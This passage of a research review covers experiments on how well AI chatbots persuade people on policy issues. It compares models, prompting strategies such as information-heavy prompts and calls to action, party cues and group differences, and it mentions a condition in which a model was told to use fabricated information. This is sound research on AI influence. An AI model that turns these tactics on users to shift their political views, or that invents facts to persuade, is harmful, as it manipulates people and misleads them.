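| Immigration: against reduced fees | 7 (5 to 9) | 6 (4 to 9) |
| Minimum wage: for the increase | 17 (13 to 20) | 11 (8 to 13) |
| Minimum wage: against the increase | 13 (10 to 16) | 16 (14 to 18) |

Every model moved people towards the side it argued, whether for or against, on both issues and by both measures. All the 95% intervals exclude zero, which is strong evidence that the direction of the effect holds for these two issues. The size of the effect varied, however. On the full scale, arguments for reduced fees had three times the effect of arguments against them, a much larger gap than the one between the two issues in the first experiment.

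Chen and colleagues conclude that the models were more persuasive when they argued for a policy, which on both issues is the Democratic side. They base this mainly on the share of people who changed sides. But on the full scale, all four models had larger effects when they argued against the minimum wage increase, although only Claude and Grok showed a gap clearly larger than chance would produce. Velez and colleagues found a similar pattern in their experiment on basic income, where supporters of the payment moved further than opponents. These results give no sign that models are generally better at persuading people towards the left or towards the right.

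As in the experiment on basic income, these comparisons can't isolate the effect of the side argued, because nobody heard arguments for their own side. Chen and colleagues suggest that the models may argue better for Democratic positions, that people with conservative views may be easier to persuade, that people who take paid surveys may be unusual, or that the pattern may be specific to these issues. Only an experiment that assigns the side at random could separate the first two explanations.

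The appendix combines the effects for the two sides into one estimate per issue for each model, and these estimates are easy to misread. For Claude, the combined shift in the share on its side was 19.3 percentage points on immigration (95% interval −4.5 to 43.1) and 16.7 points on the minimum wage (13.9 to 19.5). The immigration interval includes zero, but Claude clearly persuaded people in both directions on that issue, by 31.4 points when it argued for reduced fees and 7.1 points when it argued against them. The interval is very wide because the method, a random-effects meta-analysis, treats the two results as a sample from a wider population of possible effects, and two results so far apart provide little information about that population's average.

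The appendix also gives each combined estimate's I², the share of the variation between results that reflects real differences rather than chance. For immigration, recalculating I² from the separate results gives between 94% and 98%, depending on the model. The appendix prints these values as proportions with a percent sign added ("1%" or "0.9%"), which wrongly suggests almost no real differences.

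For the minimum wage, I² is zero for all four models when the outcome is the share of people on the chatbot's side, but between about 35% and 85% when the outcome is the full scale. The contrast between a variable issue and a stable one therefore depends partly on the outcome measure. It also concerns variation between the two sides of each issue, and two issues are too few to usefully estimate how much effects vary from one issue to another.

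The ranking of the models was more consistent across issues than the size of the effects. In the second experiment, Grok 4 had the smallest effect for both sides of both issues on every measure. Claude had the largest effect in five of the eight comparisons and GPT-5 in the other three. The August experiment produced a similar order, with an earlier Claude model first on both issues. Chen and colleagues infer that a model's persuasive ability is general rather than specific to an issue. The results fit that claim, though they cover only two issues. If it holds, it would help anyone who has to test a new model without covering hundreds of issues.

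### When a persuasion technique does not carry over

A finding about how to persuade can also depend on the experiment that produced it. In the British study, the most persuasive of the eight sets of instructions was the information prompt, which tells the model to lead with new facts, evidence and research findings. Its average effect was 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for the basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible.

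The gain from the information prompt varied even within that study. When a mix of models argued the ten original stances, the information prompt increased persuasion by 1.41 points over the basic instruction. Instructions to argue like a professional debater increased it by 1.97 points, although the difference between the two gains could be due to chance. When GPT-4o alone argued the 697 stances, the gains were 2.65 points for the information prompt and 1.11 for the debate instructions. Both the stances and the models had changed, so either could explain the information prompt's larger gain.

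In their August experiment, Chen and colleagues again compared the same information prompt with a plain instruction to persuade. They found no clear overall advantage for the information prompt, because the result depended on the model. The table gives effects on the full scale, converted to 0–100 units and combined across issues.

| Model | Plain instruction | Information prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
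| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.1 | 16.3 | +2.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.0 | 14.9 | +2.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.8 | 12.4 | −2.4 |
| Grok 4 (August) | 11.7 | 12.5 | +0.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.6 | 16.2 | +3.6 |
| Gemini 3 | 12.0 | 13.5 | +1.5 |
| GPT-5 | 17.0 | 11.0 | −5.9 |
| Grok 4 (November) | 8.2 | 12.5 | +4.3 |

In the November experiment, GPT-5 was the most persuasive model with the plain instruction and the least persuasive with the information prompt. The drop occurred on both issues and for both sides of each issue. The estimated gains for the other models are similar to those in the British study, though some are small enough to be due to chance.

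Claude and GPT-5 argued about the same two issues, so the choice of issues can't explain why the prompt worked for Claude but not for GPT-5. The drop isn't a lasting feature of OpenAI's models either. In the British study, the information prompt helped GPT-4.5 and the March 2025 version of GPT-4o more than it helped an older version of GPT-4o. That pattern held for OpenAI's models in spring 2025 but had reversed for the ones that Chen and colleagues tested later that year. The country and the issues also changed, so the age of the models may not be the only reason.

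To find out what GPT-5 did differently, Chen and colleagues had another model rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasion strategies on a scale from 1 to 5. Under the information prompt, GPT-5 cited many more sources and numbers, but it also hedged more and less often urged people to act, for example by contacting their representative. Across all the conversations, opinions changed more when the model made more calls to action and less when it hedged more. Citing sources and numbers was almost unrelated to how much opinions changed.

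These ratings suggest an explanation but do not establish one, because a model may urge people to act only after they have started to agree. The British evidence on factual claims is stronger evidence of causation, because the researchers assigned the instructions at random. But each set of instructions changed several things about a conversation at once, and the results for GPT-5 show that more facts do not always mean more persuasion.

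### Comparing separate studies

Another way to study differences between issues is to compare experiments on different issues. On a 0–100 scale, Bai and colleagues found effects of about 2 to 4 points on six American policies, Hackenburg and colleagues found 9.4 points on British stances, and Chen and colleagues found 13 to 14 points on the minimum wage and immigration. But Bai and colleagues tested static messages written by models from 2022, while Chen and colleagues tested conversations with models from 2025. Either difference could produce the gap between their results even if all the issues were equally easy to move, so the comparison doesn't show that it is harder to persuade people about a carbon tax than about the minimum wage.

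The studies also differ in their participants, and much of the apparent difference between the British and American results disappears when the comparison is limited to people who initially disagreed with the model. In the November experiment by Chen and colleagues, everyone heard arguments against their own opinion, and the average effects were about 13 points on immigration and 15 on the minimum wage. The British study's average of 9.4 points includes people who already agreed with the model and had less room to move. Among those who initially disagreed, the average was 15.2 points.

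Samples from the same recruitment company can differ enough to change the estimated effect of the same message on the same issue. Chen and colleagues wanted to use a campaign advertisement against the minimum wage increase as a comparison with human persuasion, but because of a technical fault, participants saw a blank page. They instead used an earlier study in which the advertisement had shifted 9.7% of participants. When they reweighted that study to match their own participants on traits such as age, ideology and party, the estimate fell to 5.9%. If the two studies had covered different issues, a difference of that size could easily have been mistaken for a difference between issues.

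*A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies, with 17,422 participants, that compared models with human persuaders. The average difference was close to zero (0.02 SD), but results varied between studies far more than chance would explain (I² = 76%). The model, the conversation design and the subject area together accounted for 82% of the variation between studies, though none had a statistically significant effect when tested separately. The meta-analysis therefore doesn't establish how much of the variation is due to subject area alone.

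That figure is weak evidence for an explanation because the seven studies supplied only 12 estimates, and with so few, several characteristics can fit the results closely by coincidence. The characteristics also tend to change together. If the studies of conversations mostly use newer models and the studies of static messages mostly use older ones, no calculation can fully separate the effect of the format from that of the model. The meta-analysis also measured AI's advantage over people, which could be zero both on an issue where AI and people persuade strongly and on one where neither does.

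An experiment that covers many issues avoids most of this confounding, because the models, format and source of participants stay the same across issues. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* is a small-scale example that covered ten issues. AI was ahead of the experts on each of them.

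## What makes an issue easy or hard to move

Several features of an issue might make opinions on it easy or hard to move. Researchers can't randomly vary how familiar immigration is or how controversial the minimum wage is, so most of the evidence comes from comparing issues that also differ in other ways. Experiments that randomise something about the message, such as its source, give firmer evidence about causes.

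The features of an issue are also easy to confuse with those of the people who have opinions on it. If knowledge makes people harder to persuade, well-informed people should move less than others on the same issue. But opinions on familiar issues won't necessarily move less than opinions on obscure ones, because familiar issues may also have the best arguments.

### Room to move

Someone who starts at 95 on a 0–100 scale can move up by at most 5 points, so an issue on which most people already agree with the chatbot should show a small average effect. Hackenburg and colleagues chose their first ten stances partly to avoid this problem. The ceiling could also explain why their average effect was 9.4 points overall but 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed.

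That gap could appear even if opponents are no easier to persuade, because they have further to move. Suppose opponents start at 25 and everyone else at 75, and a conversation closes one-fifth of anyone's distance to 100. Opponents then move 15 points and the others 5. If 44% of participants are opponents, the average shift is 9.4 points.

The same arithmetic can create differences between issues. With these invented numbers, the effect would be 12 points on an issue that 70% of people initially oppose, and 7 points on one that 20% initially oppose. To find out whether the issues themselves differ, researchers would have to compare people with the same starting opinion on each.

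Under a strict ceiling, arguments would push everyone up by 15 points unless they reached the end of the scale first, so people starting at 70 would move the full 15. For initial supporters to average only 5 points, at least half would have to start above 90. Under the proportional rule, someone at 70 would move 6 points, perhaps because a person who mostly agrees has few doubts left to remove. A finer scale would not change that. Measuring how far people who start between 60 and 80 move would help to distinguish the two accounts.

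AI's advantage over human persuaders also appears larger among people who agreed less at the start. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, AI's lead was 8.7 points at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 points at the 75th, which the researchers partly attribute to people who agreed less having more room to change. Starting opinions were not randomly assigned, however, so opponents may differ from supporters in other ways. Across 20 survey experiments, Coppock (2016) found that people moved in the direction of the information they received regardless of their initial beliefs. Supporters can therefore be moved too, although this does not show that they are as persuadable as opponents.

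### Knowledge and earlier exposure

People who have followed a debate for years may have heard the best arguments before an experiment begins. Political scientists call this earlier exposure pretreatment, and Slothuus (2015) describes it in *Assessing the Influence of Political Parties on Public Opinion* as a challenge for measuring how parties influence opinion. The control group has heard the arguments too, so the experiment measures only the effect of hearing them again. An argument that once changed many minds could therefore show almost no effect.

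This explanation predicts smaller effects on familiar issues, and a debate experiment offers some support. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), 820 Americans each had a short debate with GPT-4 or another person on one of 30 topics. Separate raters had scored their own knowledge of each topic from 1 to 5. For each additional point in a topic's average score, the odds that a participant's opinion changed were 72.9% lower (95% interval 35.1% to 88.7%). If half the participants changed their opinions on one topic, this estimate implies that about 21% would do so on a topic rated one point higher.

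The outcome counted any change of opinion, including movement away from the opponent's side, so it measures how settled opinions were rather than how persuasive the arguments were. The result is also a correlation across 30 topics. How much participants themselves had thought about the topic made less difference. Each point on that scale went with 11% lower odds of change, and the interval included zero, so the stronger result for topics could reflect something else that well-known topics share.

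AI persuaders led human persuaders by 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and by 5.4 points among those who knew more. The smaller lead could mean either that AI was less persuasive with knowledgeable people or that humans were more persuasive with them.

Familiarity with an issue doesn't prevent persuasion. Americans have argued about the minimum wage for decades, yet the chatbots tested by Chen and colleagues clearly moved opinion on it. People who know an issue well may not have heard the particular fact that a chatbot gives in reply to their own objection. None of these experiments tested pretreatment directly by giving some people, chosen at random, the arguments a few weeks before the conversation and checking whether the conversation then moved them less.

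### Strength of opinion

Strongly held opinions might resist arguments even when people have heard few of them, because the opinion rests on a value or on personal experience. Salvi and colleagues designed their experiment partly to examine this. They began with 60 topics and had 20 raters per topic give their own opinions from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). A topic's strength was the average distance of these answers from the neutral score of 3, so a topic that split raters evenly between 1 and 5 had the maximum strength of 2.

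The researchers removed the ten most one-sided topics and then the 20 that raters considered hardest to debate. They divided the remaining 30 into three equal groups by strength. The low-strength group included whether to keep the penny in circulation, the middle group included using animals in research, and the high-strength group included considering race in college admissions.

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports the final results from 900 participants. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent, the odds that the opponent ended up agreeing more with it were 81.2% higher than in debates between two people. The advantage was strong for low- and medium-strength topics. For high-strength topics it was 64.2%, with an interval from −14.7% to +216.1%, and was not statistically significant. In an *Author Correction* (2026),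 Salvi and colleagues withdrew the claim that GPT-4 did significantly better with personal information than without it.

GPT-4 may still have an advantage when opinions are strong. Each group contains only a third of the debates, and the interval is wide enough that the advantage on those topics could be larger than average. In Salvi and colleagues' originally planned analysis, the advantage was significant in all three groups. The advantage is also measured against human opponents, so it can't show whether strong opinions made GPT-4 itself less persuasive.

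The working paper shows a more basic problem with the groups, which is that how strongly raters felt about a topic correlated very poorly with how strongly participants felt about it. Participants also changed their answers about equally often in all three groups. Their own opinions predicted change much better, but in an unexpected way. People with moderate opinions had 73.3% higher odds of changing their answers than neutral people, while people with strong opinions changed about as often as neutral people. These results come from one experiment with a five-point scale, but they give little reason to label a whole topic as hard to move because some people feel strongly about it.

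The researchers randomised which topic each person debated, but not the strength of opinion. They also excluded technical topics, such as the filibuster (a US Senate procedure for blocking votes), and topics that needed research, such as whether humans are the main cause of climate change. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about obscure issues.

### Party divisions

When the parties disagree, people may judge an argument by which party it helps. If so, arguments from neutral sources should have little effect on issues that divide the parties, and an endorsement from one party should move its supporters toward the endorsed position and the other party's supporters away from it. In *Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues*, Guisinger and Saunders tested this on nine foreign policy issues in a 2012 survey of about 2,000 Americans. An elite cue is a statement of what experts or political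 leaders think.

Everyone read a short description of each issue. A control group read nothing else, while the other groups also read an expert view, which the researchers randomly attributed to experts with no stated party, Democratic experts or Republican experts. The information was otherwise identical. The table shows the percentage of the control group that already held the expert view, and the change in that percentage after each message. In each pair of figures, the first is for Democrats and the second is for Republicans.

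| Expert view | Control group agreeing (%) | Experts with no stated party | Democratic experts | Republican experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the World Trade Organization (WTO) more in disputes | 19 / 13 | +16 / +23 | +20 / +23 | +4 / +34 |
| Don't retaliate over China's currency | 13 / 8 | +23 / +16 | +16 / +18 | +12 / +20 |
| Join the International Criminal Court | 8 / 36 | +12 / +27 | +13 / +17 | +4 / +27 |
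| Intervene in Syria | 13 / 20 | +9 / +1 | +5 / +2 | +1 / +7 |
| Shift the military's focus to China | 38 / 56 | +7 / +9 | +9 / −6 | −1 / +5 |
| Accept rulings of an investment court (ICSID) | 43 / 17 | +11 / +4 | +6 / +1 | −4 / +8 |
| Reduce the military's use of fossil fuels | 78 / 52 | +4 / +6 | +2 / −1 | +4 / +3 |
| Don't bomb Iran's nuclear sites | 60 / 22 | +3 / +5 | +2 / +3 | +7 / +6 |
| Limit emissions by cap and trade | 58 / 18 | +1 / 0 | 0 / 0 | −11 / +11 |

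Changes of 7 points or less could easily be due to chance, as could all those for ICSID, which had half the usual sample.

Guisinger and Saunders explain the pattern by how many people in the control group did not yet share the expert view and how far apart the parties were in that group. The first three messages had large effects on both parties, even without a party label. On Iran and cap and trade, where the parties were about 40 points apart, the neutral message had almost no effect. On cap and trade, the Republican label raised agreement by 11 points among Republicans and lowered it by 11 among Democrats, who had initially favoured the policy.

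The label's effect on each issue was estimated by randomisation, but the claim that party division explains why the issues differ rests on a comparison of nine issues, and division is hard to separate from how much room opinion had to move. A rough calculation from the table gives a correlation of about −0.6 between the neutral message's average effect and the gap between the parties, and almost the same correlation with initial agreement. With nine issues, both 95% intervals run from about −0.9 to +0.1. The criminal court also fits the explanation poorly. Guisinger and Saunders class it with the less divided issues, mainly because so few people held the expert view, but the parties were 28 points apart, further than on military fuel or ICSID, and the neutral message still worked well.

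Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023) tested party influence more directly in a larger experiment, reported in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*. They used 24 policy issues and 48 messages containing arguments and evidence, and randomised whether people also learned that their own party's leader, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite position. The messages were just as persuasive when they contradicted the leader. According to Rand's summary, *Have we become too partisan to be swayed*, people treated the leader's position and the argument as two separate pieces of evidence, and the pattern held across a wide range of issues. Brailey and Kelly (2024), in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, reproduced the results, which also held up in several further checks.

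This is the best evidence on the question, and it counts heavily against the idea that party loyalty stops people from responding to arguments. It doesn't settle whether polarised issues are harder to move, because the leaders' positions came without the supporting arguments that partisan media would supply, and reading one sentence about Trump's position can't reproduce years of party conflict. But research on COVID-19, an issue with plenty of such conflict, supports the same conclusion. *Endorsements vs. information* reports experiments in which nonpartisan information often made people more willing to take precautions and rarely divided the parties. Partisan endorsements often reduced people's intention to get vaccinated, and Trump's endorsement had opposite effects on different groups.

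Party divisions may affect a chatbot's persuasiveness mainly by changing what people think of the chatbot. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports that models persuade people less when they seem politically biased. A chatbot might therefore be less persuasive on a polarised issue because its arguments make it look partisan, even if people would still consider the same arguments from a neutral source.

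### The supply of facts

If chatbots persuade mainly with facts, they should be most persuasive where the facts are plentiful, favourable and new to the listener. This could explain differences between issues and between the two sides of one issue. The information prompt made chatbots more persuasive in the British experiments, which suggests that the information in a conversation matters.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* also limited some AI persuaders to the typical length and speed of elite debaters. Their replies fell from around 300 words to 51 and took about 92 seconds. The limits reduced the persuasive effect by 4.2 points and eliminated AI's lead over debaters who had trained against it. Because the limits changed speed, length and the amount of information together, the whole loss can't be attributed to missing facts.

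Both experiments varied how much information the model used, but the explanation is about how much information is available on the issue. A model can also invent facts when it has too few real ones. Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information and found no gain in persuasion over the ordinary instruction to use facts (−0.73 points, p = 0.16). However, the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so the experiment was a weak test of large-scale invention.

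Across the ten issues in the contest with human persuaders, AI's lead ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 points. That range could come from an uneven supply of facts, differences in how well people argued, or chance. A better test would give models a fixed file of evidence on each issue and randomly vary how much it contained for each side. The supply of facts is a plausible explanation for the differences between issues, but so far there is almost no direct evidence for it.

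### Two hard cases

Intervention in Syria was a familiar issue by 2013, and the parties were not divided over it. More than 80% of people did not share the expert view, so many could still be persuaded. Both features that Guisinger and Saunders use predict large effects, but the messages had little effect in 2012. The researchers repeated the experiment in August and September 2013, when Syria dominated the news after a chemical attack. By then there was almost no gap between the parties, and the effects were close to zero.

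Pretreatment could explain the 2013 result, but it fits the 2012 result less well, because Syria was much less prominent then. About as many people answered "don't know" on Syria as on China's currency, where the same kind of message moved opinion by 16 to 23 points. Guisinger and Saunders suggest that the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan had left supporters of both parties weary of military action, and find that this weariness was related to opinions on Syria. Strength of opinion therefore explains this case best, though they proposed that explanation after seeing the result. The case also shows that people can hold firm views on an issue without dividing by party.

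The opposite case is an obscure issue on which the parties have just taken sides. The knowledge explanation predicts that arguments will move people easily, while the polarisation explanation predicts that each side will listen only to its own party. In the WTO experiment, 74% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans in the control group answered "don't know". Republicans responded as strongly to Democratic experts as to experts with no stated party, but Democrats barely responded to Republican experts. Obscurity thus left people open to arguments, though a party label could still make some of them less responsive. But each person saw only one party's experts, so the experiment did not recreate an open conflict between the parties.

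*Estimating the persistence of party cue influence in a panel survey experiment* summarises evidence that when parties take opposing positions, people tend to move towards their own party and away from the other. If people treat arguments and party positions as separate pieces of evidence, a chatbot could still move both parties' supporters by a similar amount, but the two groups would start further apart. Supporters of the party whose position it argued against would have more room to move than the other party's supporters.

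People can also divide over an obscure issue because they already disagree about a familiar one. Solar geoengineering, or cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, is little known, but people can judge it by what they already think about climate change. In *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions*, Republicans' policy preferences hardly changed whatever the source or framing of the message. Among Democrats, a source from their own party raised support for combining geoengineering with emissions cuts only from 62% to 65%. A forecast for a new issue therefore needs to account for which older opinions people will apply to it, as well as how many people have heard of it.

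## Whether social groups respond differently

Researchers disagree about how much an argument's effect depends on who hears it. Coppock (2022) argues in *Persuasion in Parallel* that supporters of both American parties update their views roughly in parallel, and disputes the belief that information people dislike often pushes their views in the opposite direction. The book draws on 23 randomised experiments, according to EGAP, a research network to which Coppock belongs. In an earlier manuscript, Coppock makes the broader claim that everyone updates "in the same direction by about the same amount".

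In an example Coppock gave the Yale Alumni Magazine, evidence that free school lunches reduce the dropout rate can make both supporters and opponents view the lunches more favourably, so the two sides move in parallel and still disagree. In a panel discussion Coppock organised on the book, Diana Mutz asked whether this means the sides will never converge. The gap would stay the same, but they could still end up on the same side of the issue. If supporters average 70 on a 0–100 scale and opponents 40, and a message moves both by 15 points, the averages become 85 and 55, so the average opponent now leans towards the policy.

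Research on advertising also suggests that social groups respond similarly. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) ran 59 experiments on political advertisements, and their title reports small effects "regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver". But small effects leave little room for groups to differ. If half the audience responds twice as strongly as the other half, an advertisement that moves opinion by 1 point on average changes the gap between their opinions by only 0.7 points, while a chatbot that moves opinion by 14 points on average changes it by more than 9. Few experiments could detect a 0.7-point change, but a 9-point change would matter to anyone predicting whom a chatbot will sway.

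The opposing view is that identity, party loyalty or distrust makes some groups resist persuasion. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, cite decades of research in which people discounted sources that seemed politically hostile or looked for reasons to reject evidence that threatened their side. They also cite Kim's (2025) experiment on the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law of 2010. Information about the law moved opinion by 6 percentage points in ordinary conditions, but by only 3 when Kim first reinforced people's party identity and then presented the information in uncivil language. People still moved in the intended direction, and most of the dispute about groups is likewise about how far they move.

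### Persuaded in every group, but equally?

To find out whether groups respond differently, researchers have to estimate the difference between the groups' effects and put an interval around that difference. Claims about groups often rest instead on whether each group's effect is statistically significant on its own. Suppose the minimum-wage chatbot moves Democrats by 8 points and Republicans by 3, and both effects are significant. The chatbot persuades both groups, but the effects are far from equal. Now suppose it moves both groups by 5 points, but the study has so few Republicans that their interval includes zero. A reader might wrongly conclude that Republicans resisted.

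In the 2022 experiments on static messages, Bai and colleagues found that the effect of model-written messages differed by 5.16 points between the strongest Democrats and the strongest Republicans (95% interval 2.16 to 8.16). The gap was 3.93 points (0.90 to 6.95) for messages written by people and 2.42 points (−0.65 to 5.48) for messages that a model wrote and people selected. Only the last interval includes zero, but the three overlap so much that the gaps could be identical, so the results don't show that only the selected messages worked equally well on both parties. The similar gap for human messages also suggests that the difference between parties had little to do with AI.

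Bai and colleagues also found that people who already supported the policy moved further, by about 2.5 points for every 50 points of initial support. This may reflect the same difference as the party result, since Democrats probably supported these policies more to begin with. The direction is surprising, because people who start near the top of the scale have less room to move up.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, tested chatbots that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump with 2,306 Americans. The share of participants who intended to vote for Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points after they talked with the pro-Harris chatbot. The size of this change did not differ significantly between Harris and Trump supporters, but the interval for the difference ran from −2.0 to 1.7 points. For the pro-Trump chatbot, the change was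 1.4 points and the interval for the difference ran from −1.1 to 2.5. Both intervals allow for differences about as large as the change itself, or larger, so these results do not show that the two groups responded equally.

The voting intentions of the candidate's opponents and supporters shifted by similar amounts, but may have done so for different reasons. Lin and colleagues suggest that the chatbots changed preferences mainly among opponents, and made existing supporters more likely to vote. If so, the similarity might disappear in an election where nearly all supporters already planned to vote.

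Researchers who want to show that groups respond equally should decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, then check whether the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that limit. If the limit is 3 points, an interval from −2 to 2 supports equality, but one from −6 to 6 does not, even though neither shows a significant difference.

### The cost of comparing groups

Confidence intervals for group differences tend to be wide because each group contains only part of the sample and the difference combines the errors from both groups. Suppose the sample consists of two equal groups and the standard error of the effect in the whole sample is s. Each group contains half the people, so the standard error of the effect within each group is √2 × s. The errors in the two groups are independent, so their variances add, and the standard error of the difference is √(2s² +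 2s²), or 2s.

The invented minimum-wage experiment, with 800 participants and no earlier opinion question, has a standard error of about 1.8 points, which gives it about an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 5 points. If half the participants are Democrats and half are Republicans, the standard error of the difference in effect between the two groups is about 3.5 points, roughly twice as large. Suppose the true difference is 2.5 points, half the size of the main effect. The ratio of the difference to its standard error is then about a quarter of the ratio for the main effect. Because standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, researchers would need about 16 times as many participants, or 12,800, to have the same chance of detecting the difference.

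With 800 participants, researchers would detect the difference only about 11% of the time. An estimate would have to reach 6.9 points to be significant, nearly three times the true difference. Small studies therefore miss most real differences between groups and greatly overestimate the few they detect. Asking participants for their opinions beforehand helps, but in this example it raises the chance of detection only to about 37%.

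Groups of unequal size are even harder to compare. If a group makes up a share f of the sample, the standard error of the difference between it and everyone else is s/√(f(1 − f)), where s is the standard error of the effect in the whole sample. This is 3.3s for a group that makes up a tenth of the sample and 2s for one that makes up half, so researchers need almost three times as many participants to get the same precision for the smaller group.

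### Testing many groups at once

Researchers rarely compare only one pair of groups, and if they test whether persuasion varies with enough different traits, they will usually find one that seems to matter even if none does. They usually call a result significant when its p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no true difference, is below 0.05. If they test 14 traits that don't matter and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95^14, or 51%.

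The Benjamini–Hochberg correction limits false findings when researchers run many tests. Researchers sort the p-values from smallest to largest and give each a threshold of 0.05 multiplied by its rank and divided by the number of tests. With 14 tests, the thresholds are 0.0036 for the smallest p-value, 0.0071 for the next, and so on up to 0.05. They then find the largest p-value that does not exceed its threshold, and accept that result and every result with a smaller p-value. If the tests are independent, false findings should make up no more than 5% of the accepted results on average.

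Suppose the four smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.006, 0.02 and 0.04, and the other ten are above 0.05. Without the correction, four traits would seem to matter. With it, only the two smallest pass, because 0.02 is above its threshold of 0.0107 and 0.04 is above 0.0143. The correction protects against false discoveries, but it can't recover real differences that the tests missed, and it makes real differences slightly harder to detect.

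### AI against expert humans

Some of the most detailed results by group come from *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), later revised as *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Its four experiments compared AI with human persuaders and included 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy stances and then talked live by text, typically for 14 minutes. They were randomly assigned to an AI persuader, a human persuader, or a control conversation with ChatGPT about something non-political. The AI persuaders included versions of Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini, all instructed to lead with information. Participants were not told whether their partner was a person or an AI.

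To find strong human opponents, the researchers ran a tournament with 1,154 ordinary people, invited roughly the top tenth, and also recruited 56 elite debaters. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the stances by vote, picking those they expected to argue best, and did about eight hours of paid preparation. Later, 43 of them returned for coaching with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The most persuasive people in most of the groups could win £1,000.

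| Human persuaders | Number | Effect against control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

No individual person was more persuasive than AI either. In the first two experiments, AI's average effect was 13.9 points, while the most persuasive person, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9. AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. With limits on its speed and length, it made only about 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Five to ten months later, among the participants who answered a follow-up survey, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. In the fourth experiment, AI also outperformed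 professional canvassers at raising money for charity.

AI's lead was significant on all ten issues. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also divided participants into 49 groups by 14 demographic, political and psychological traits, and found a significant lead in 45 groups (46 in the first version). The other four groups do not necessarily resist AI. Even if the lead were the same in every group, tests with a 92% chance of detecting it would miss it in about four.

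After the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, the lead varied significantly with only two of the 14 traits: prior agreement with the stance and knowledge of the issue. The lead differed by only 1.6 points between the two levels of knowledge that the researchers compared, so the study could detect fairly small differences on a trait measured on a scale for everyone. This makes large differences on similar traits less likely, but it is much weaker evidence about small groups of people, for whom the estimates are less precise.

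The article reports AI's effect against the control group for the sample as a whole, but its comparisons between groups all concern AI's lead over human persuaders. That lead can be the same across groups even if AI's own effect varies widely. Suppose AI moves young people by 18 points and older people by 9, while human persuaders move them by 12 and 3. AI leads by 6 points in both groups, but its own effect is twice as large among the young.

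The researchers have published their data, so others could estimate AI's own effect by group. The first two experiments include 6,489 conversations with unconstrained AI and 1,547 control conversations. A rough calculation from the published intervals suggests that the 95% interval for a difference between two equal halves of the sample would be about ±2 points. It would be about ±3.4 points for a tenth of the sample compared with the rest, and about ±7 for a group of 2%. This calculation treats every conversation as independent, but many people had several, so the real intervals would probably be somewhat wider. Researchers could use the data to detect whether AI moves men much further than women, but not whether it moves a small religious minority a few points less than everyone else.

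### Doubts about the source

Participants in the contest did not know when they were talking with AI, which removed one likely reason for groups to differ. In ordinary use, people know they are talking with a chatbot, and some may think it favours the other side. DiGiuseppe and Robison tested how people respond when they have reason to think it does.

Their experiment, in December 2025 and January 2026, included 2,144 Americans. In three rounds of conversation, GPT-4.1 tried to talk each participant out of an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Beforehand, a random quarter of participants saw no warning and another quarter saw a general caution that AI systems can be biased. The others read a light or heavy version of a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards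 the party they opposed. The heavy version added facts about Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Altman had donated to both Joe Biden's campaign and Donald Trump's inaugural fund, so the researchers could give supporters of either party a true reason for suspicion.

Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points with the light partisan warning and by 0.86 with the heavy one. The heavy warning reduced the change by 0.34 points, or 28% (95% interval 16% to 40%). Among people who had strongly agreed with the mistaken belief, the share who abandoned it completely fell from 34.4% to 22.1%. Both partisan warnings weakened persuasion significantly more than the general caution did.

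The heavy warning may have removed more than 28% of the persuasion. Everyone in the main comparison talked with the chatbot, so the 1.20-point fall includes any drift in people's answers. DiGiuseppe and Robison selected participants because they agreed with a mistaken belief at the start, and some of them would probably have given a milder answer the next time anyway. If 0.2 points of the fall would have happened without any arguments, the real persuasion was 1.0 points and the heavy warning removed about a third of it. The 0.34-point estimate is sound either way, because the researchers assigned the warnings at random.

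Participants still listened to the model after the warnings. After the heavy warning, they wrote more and argued more, with little sign that they simply dismissed the model. This fits the idea that people look for counterarguments when their political identity is threatened, but it might also be a sensible response to learning that a source could be slanted.

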